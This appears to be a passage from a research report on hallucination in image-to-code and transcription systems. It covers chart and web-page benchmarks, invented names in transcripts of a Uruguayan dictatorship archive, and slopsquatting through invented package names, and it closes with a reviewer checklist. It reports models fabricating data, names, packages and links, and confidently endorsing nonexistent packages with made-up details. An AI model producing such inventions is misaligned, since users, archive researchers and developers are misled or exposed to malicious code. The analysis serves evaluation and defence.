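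In *ICHART2Code*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (September 2026) tested four models on interactive charts, which respond when a reader points at a bar or switches off a data series. Each model attempted 377 tasks. For each task, the model received a screenshot of the chart, its data files and a written list of interactions, and had to write a single HTML file. A program opened the file in a browser and carried out the interactions. A judge model then made about 28 yes-or-no checks per chart, covering the data, the initial appearance and the interactions.

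Of the 1,508 files, 19.1% failed to run. For the 1,220 that ran, the published failure rates are 25.8% for data, 41.3% for static appearance and 27.8% for interaction. These rates are almost certainly the average share of checks failed per file, although the paper defines them as the share of charts that failed at least one check of that kind. In the paper's results table, the average data score is 60.0%, with files that didn't run counted as 0. Since 80.9% of the files ran, those files passed an average of 60.0 ÷ 80.9 ≈ 74.2% of their data checks and failed 25.8%. The other two rates match in the same way. The share of charts with at least one data fault is therefore at least 25.8%, and probably much higher.

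The same calculation gives the rates for each model:

| | Files that failed to run | Data checks failed | Appearance checks failed | Interaction checks failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 4% | 20% | 38% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15% | 21% | 31% | 25% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 15% | 28% | 44% | 28% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 39% | 58% | 46% |

GPT-5.4 mini's files failed to run about four times as often as Gemini's, but the two models failed almost the same share of data checks. A low crash rate is therefore weak evidence that the data is right.

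The most common data fault was "missing/extraneous data", which combines two opposite faults. If the data file covers January to June, a chart without March has missing data, and a chart with a bar for July has extraneous data. Only extraneous data is unsupported content. The study doesn't split the category, so it doesn't show how often the models invented data. The models also had the data files, so these faults aren't simply misreadings of the picture. A model that has only the picture may well do worse.

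The judge was also lenient on data checks. When people marked the same checks for 200 of the charts, they failed 23% of the data checks the judge had passed, while the judge failed 8% of the ones people had passed. Overall, people passed about 16% fewer data checks than the judge, so the true share of failed data checks is probably above 25.8%.

Some of these faults appear only when someone uses the chart. In one published example, a heatmap closely matched the screenshot, but pointing at a cell brought up the wrong content.

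The researchers also built a repair system, TRAIL, in which one agent tries out the chart in a browser and reports the faults, and another revises the code once. The repair seems mainly to have turned crashed charts into working ones with about the usual number of data faults. It raised the average data score by 4.98 points, but it also raised the share of files that ran by 7.89 points, and a file that doesn't run scores 0. Among charts that ran, 25.8% of data checks failed before the repair and 26.8% failed after it. The newly working charts may have been harder ones, which would hide some improvement.

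*From Charts to Code* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap for static charts drawn in Python. Its benchmark has three levels: reproducing a chart, editing one, and drawing one from a long table. The table below covers Level 2, editing, in which the model receives a picture of a chart and an instruction, such as to add a trend line. A program compares the chart type and data with those of a reference chart and scores each from 0 to 100. The scores appear to cover only the charts that ran.

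| Level 2, chart editing | Programs that ran | Chart type score | Data score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.23% | 93.86 | 62.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 96.04% | 94.52 | 64.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.20% | 93.29 | 54.88 |

The first column is a count of programs and the last is an average similarity, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. A low data score can have several causes, because many of the edits require a calculation. In one task, the models had to separate product categories with enough stock from those without, and most made errors in the analysis, the colours or the layout. A manager who trusted such a chart could reorder the wrong products. Invented values do similar harm when a model reasons from its own chart code, as in the numerical hallucination described earlier.

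On Level 3, which has long tables, only 20% to 47% of these three models' programs ran, mainly because the tables exceeded the models' input limits. Those failures are obvious, but the programs that did run produced charts with data scores of 44 to 62.

### Missing and invented parts of web pages

In *DesignBench*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, rebuild 430 web pages from screenshots, in plain HTML or in one of three popular frameworks. They examined a random quarter of the results and sorted the faults into seven types. The most common were elements of the wrong size, missing elements and elements in the wrong position. The others were compile errors, disordered layout, wrong colours and wrong text.

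None of the seven types covers an element the model invented. An annotator who found an extra newsletter box would have had to ignore it or file it under another type, such as disordered layout. The ranking therefore can't show whether models omit more elements than they invent.

DesignBench also includes a task in which the model edits an existing page on request. The fault types for that task do include "unnecessary modification", a change that nobody asked for, and it was one of the three main faults. An unrequested colour change differs from an invented element, but the result suggests that additions may look rare partly because studies of page generation don't count them.

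In their survey of image-to-code, Zhang and colleagues state that omission is the dominant fault on dense pages. They give no figures and cite two papers about generation systems. One is the DCGen study, which found many omissions but did not count inventions.

It is still plausible that models omit more elements from dense pages and invent more on sparse ones. A dense page has more elements to lose and may need more code than a model can write in one answer, while a sparse page leaves more room for invention. Measuring element precision and recall on the same pages, grouped by density, would test this.

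Inventions may do more harm than omissions, even if omissions are far more common. A shop owner will probably notice that the checkout button is missing, but is less likely to notice an invented promise of refunds within 30 days, because it looks like normal shop text. Customers may then rely on that promise.

### Pages that match the picture but have the wrong code

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TaoD2C-Bench*, examined code that would pass a visual comparison. They collected 2,861 production designs from 17 commercial platforms. Two experienced front-end engineers marked how the code should implement each design, including which ready-made components to use, which elements belong together, and how to align and position them. They also marked acceptable alternatives so that different correct programs could score equally well.

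Eight models then wrote code for 421 of the designs. They received the picture, the design file's layer data and the component documentation. In a second run, they also received the engineers' requirements. The table gives the models' average scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The code scores are F1 scores.

| | Requirements not supplied | Requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Component type | 57.4 | 75.7 |
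| Component settings | 37.2 | 61.4 |
| Grouping | 53.0 | 59.9 |
| Alignment | 23.3 | 41.1 |
| Positioning | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Visual similarity | 80.2 | 80.4 |

Supplying the requirements improved every code score by 7 to 24 points but hardly changed the appearance of the pages, so a visual comparison would have missed nearly all of the improvement. In one published example, the code puts fixed gaps between elements where the design calls for gaps that adapt to the available width. The page matches the picture at one size but won't adjust properly to other screen sizes.

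Not all of these faults are unsupported content. Three evenly spaced buttons in an image could have fixed or flexible gaps, so the model has to choose, and it often chooses differently from the engineers. Some of the requirements may also reflect the engineers' habits, although a third expert reviewed them. Appearance is still useful for roughly comparing models, since Qwen3-VL-235B came last on every visual and code score, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a particular page is ready to publish.

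A generated page can resemble its target even when many of its interactions fail. Zhang and colleagues cite results in which pages had a CLIP similarity of 0.71 to 0.79 to their targets, but only 20% to 52% of the interactions worked.

### Invented names behind low error rates

The same problem occurs in transcribed documents. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (July 2026) tested 17 systems on 175 pages from an archive of Uruguay's 1973–1985 military dictatorship. The character error rate (CER) is the number of single-character edits needed to correct a transcript, divided by the length of the correct text. Qwen 3.6, in its reasoning mode, had the lowest median CER, at 1.72%, but its mean was 11.17% because it failed badly on a few pages. The conventional program docTR had a much higher median, 5.74%, but a slightly lower mean, 10.23%.

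The researchers then read the transcripts and found three kinds of invention:

- Models added names to lists of people, even where the print was clear.
- Most of the models they show wrote plausible words for a patch with no readable text. The prompt had told them not to invent text and to mark unreadable parts.
- Models replaced people and countries with others, mostly in legible passages.

Substituting one plausible word for another barely changes the character error rate (CER). If a 2,000-character page says "Uruguay" and the model writes "Paraguay", correcting the word takes three edits, which adds 0.15 percentage points to the CER. At a CER of 1.72%, the page would have about 34 character errors. If the other 31 are misplaced commas and accents, the wrong country name is the only serious error. A repetition loop can add hundreds of wrong characters, but a reader will notice it immediately.

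When a system replaces one person's name with another's, a search for the real person no longer finds the page, and a search for the other person finds a page that never mentioned them. These errors matter particularly in an archive that supports human rights investigations. The study shows that a low character error rate can hide invented text, but it didn't measure how often this happens or the damage it does. It tested only open systems that could run locally, because the archive is sensitive.

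The researchers recommend marking names, dates and identifiers in the reference text and scoring them separately. Comparing transcripts from different systems should also help with unreadable patches, because the models tended to write different words for the same patch.

### Invented packages and links

Invented content in generated code can also create a security risk. Web code often relies on packages, which are ready-made software that developers download from public registries such as npm. A screenshot may show a calendar but not the package that draws it, so the model has to choose one. If the model invents a package name, an attacker can register that name and publish malicious code under it. A developer who then installs the suggested package gets the attacker's code. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

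*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on 270 impossible programming requests, many of which named a package that didn't exist. The models went along with the invented name in 94% of the requests for npm packages, 87% of those for Rust packages and 63% of those for Python packages. When the name was a misspelling of a real package, they went wrong in only 14% of cases. Size helped little, as the five largest models still went along with the invented npm and Rust names 85% of the time.

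The answers often included convincing details. When asked to use the nonexistent package dotenv-vault-lite, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an install command, a list of options and a security tip. MiniMax-M3 attributed another nonexistent package to Microsoft, which could persuade a developer not to check it.

The requests supplied the package names, so these rates don't show how often models invent names on their own. The requests were also text only, and the study didn't test invented links, so it doesn't measure the risk for image-to-code. To measure that risk, a tester could ask models to rebuild a set of screenshots, without naming any packages in the request, and then check whether each package in the resulting code exists. Repeating the test with written descriptions of the same pages would show whether image input makes a difference.

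A screenshot shows a link's label but usually not its address, so a model that fills in the address has to guess. If nobody owns the guessed domain, an attacker can register it and receive anyone who clicks the link. An invented address for a script is more dangerous, because the browser runs the script without a click. It is safer for the model to leave unknown addresses as placeholders and list them for the developer.

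Dasu and colleagues recommend checking package names against the registries while the model writes the code. This catches unregistered names but misses the most dangerous case, a name that an attacker has already registered. It also misses names that belong to unrelated packages. For example, MiniMax-M2.7 recommended a package called pywfm for reading oscilloscope files, but the real pywfm is a machine-learning tool. A list of approved packages gives better protection. For web pages and charts, a developer can also require that the file load without a network connection, as *ICHART2Code* does, and search the code for outside addresses.

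### What a reviewer should check first

A reviewer with limited time should start with the details that can do harm without looking wrong:

| Product | Check first | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Static chart | The number of series and points, then the highest, lowest and last values | The data file, or the picture if there is none |
| Interactive chart | The values that appear on pointing, and the result of each filter | The data file and the list of interactions |
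| Web page | Prices, promises, contact details and form fields, then the number of items in each repeated group | The screenshot |
| Document | Names, dates and numbers, then any text from faded areas | The page image |
| Code with outside dependencies | Every package name and script address, before installing or running anything | A list of approved sources |

For a web page, the next step is to open it at a different window width and try the links and buttons. Asking a model to find the faults is a poor substitute. In DesignBench, the nine models tested identified display problems with an average accuracy of 27%, although newer models may do better.

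Plausible faults tend to cost more than visible ones because people find them later, if at all. Suppose a company generates 1,000 charts, of which 190 fail to run and 20 contain a wrong value. Rerunning each failed chart costs $1 of staff time, or $190 in total. Reviewers catch half of the wrong values, and the ten that reach readers cost $100 each to correct, or $1,000 in total. In this example, wrong values are about a tenth as common as failed charts but cost about five times as much overall.

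Omissions can be just as hard to notice. A table that lacks one row usually still looks complete to someone who sees only the output, so a reviewer needs to compare the output with the original picture.
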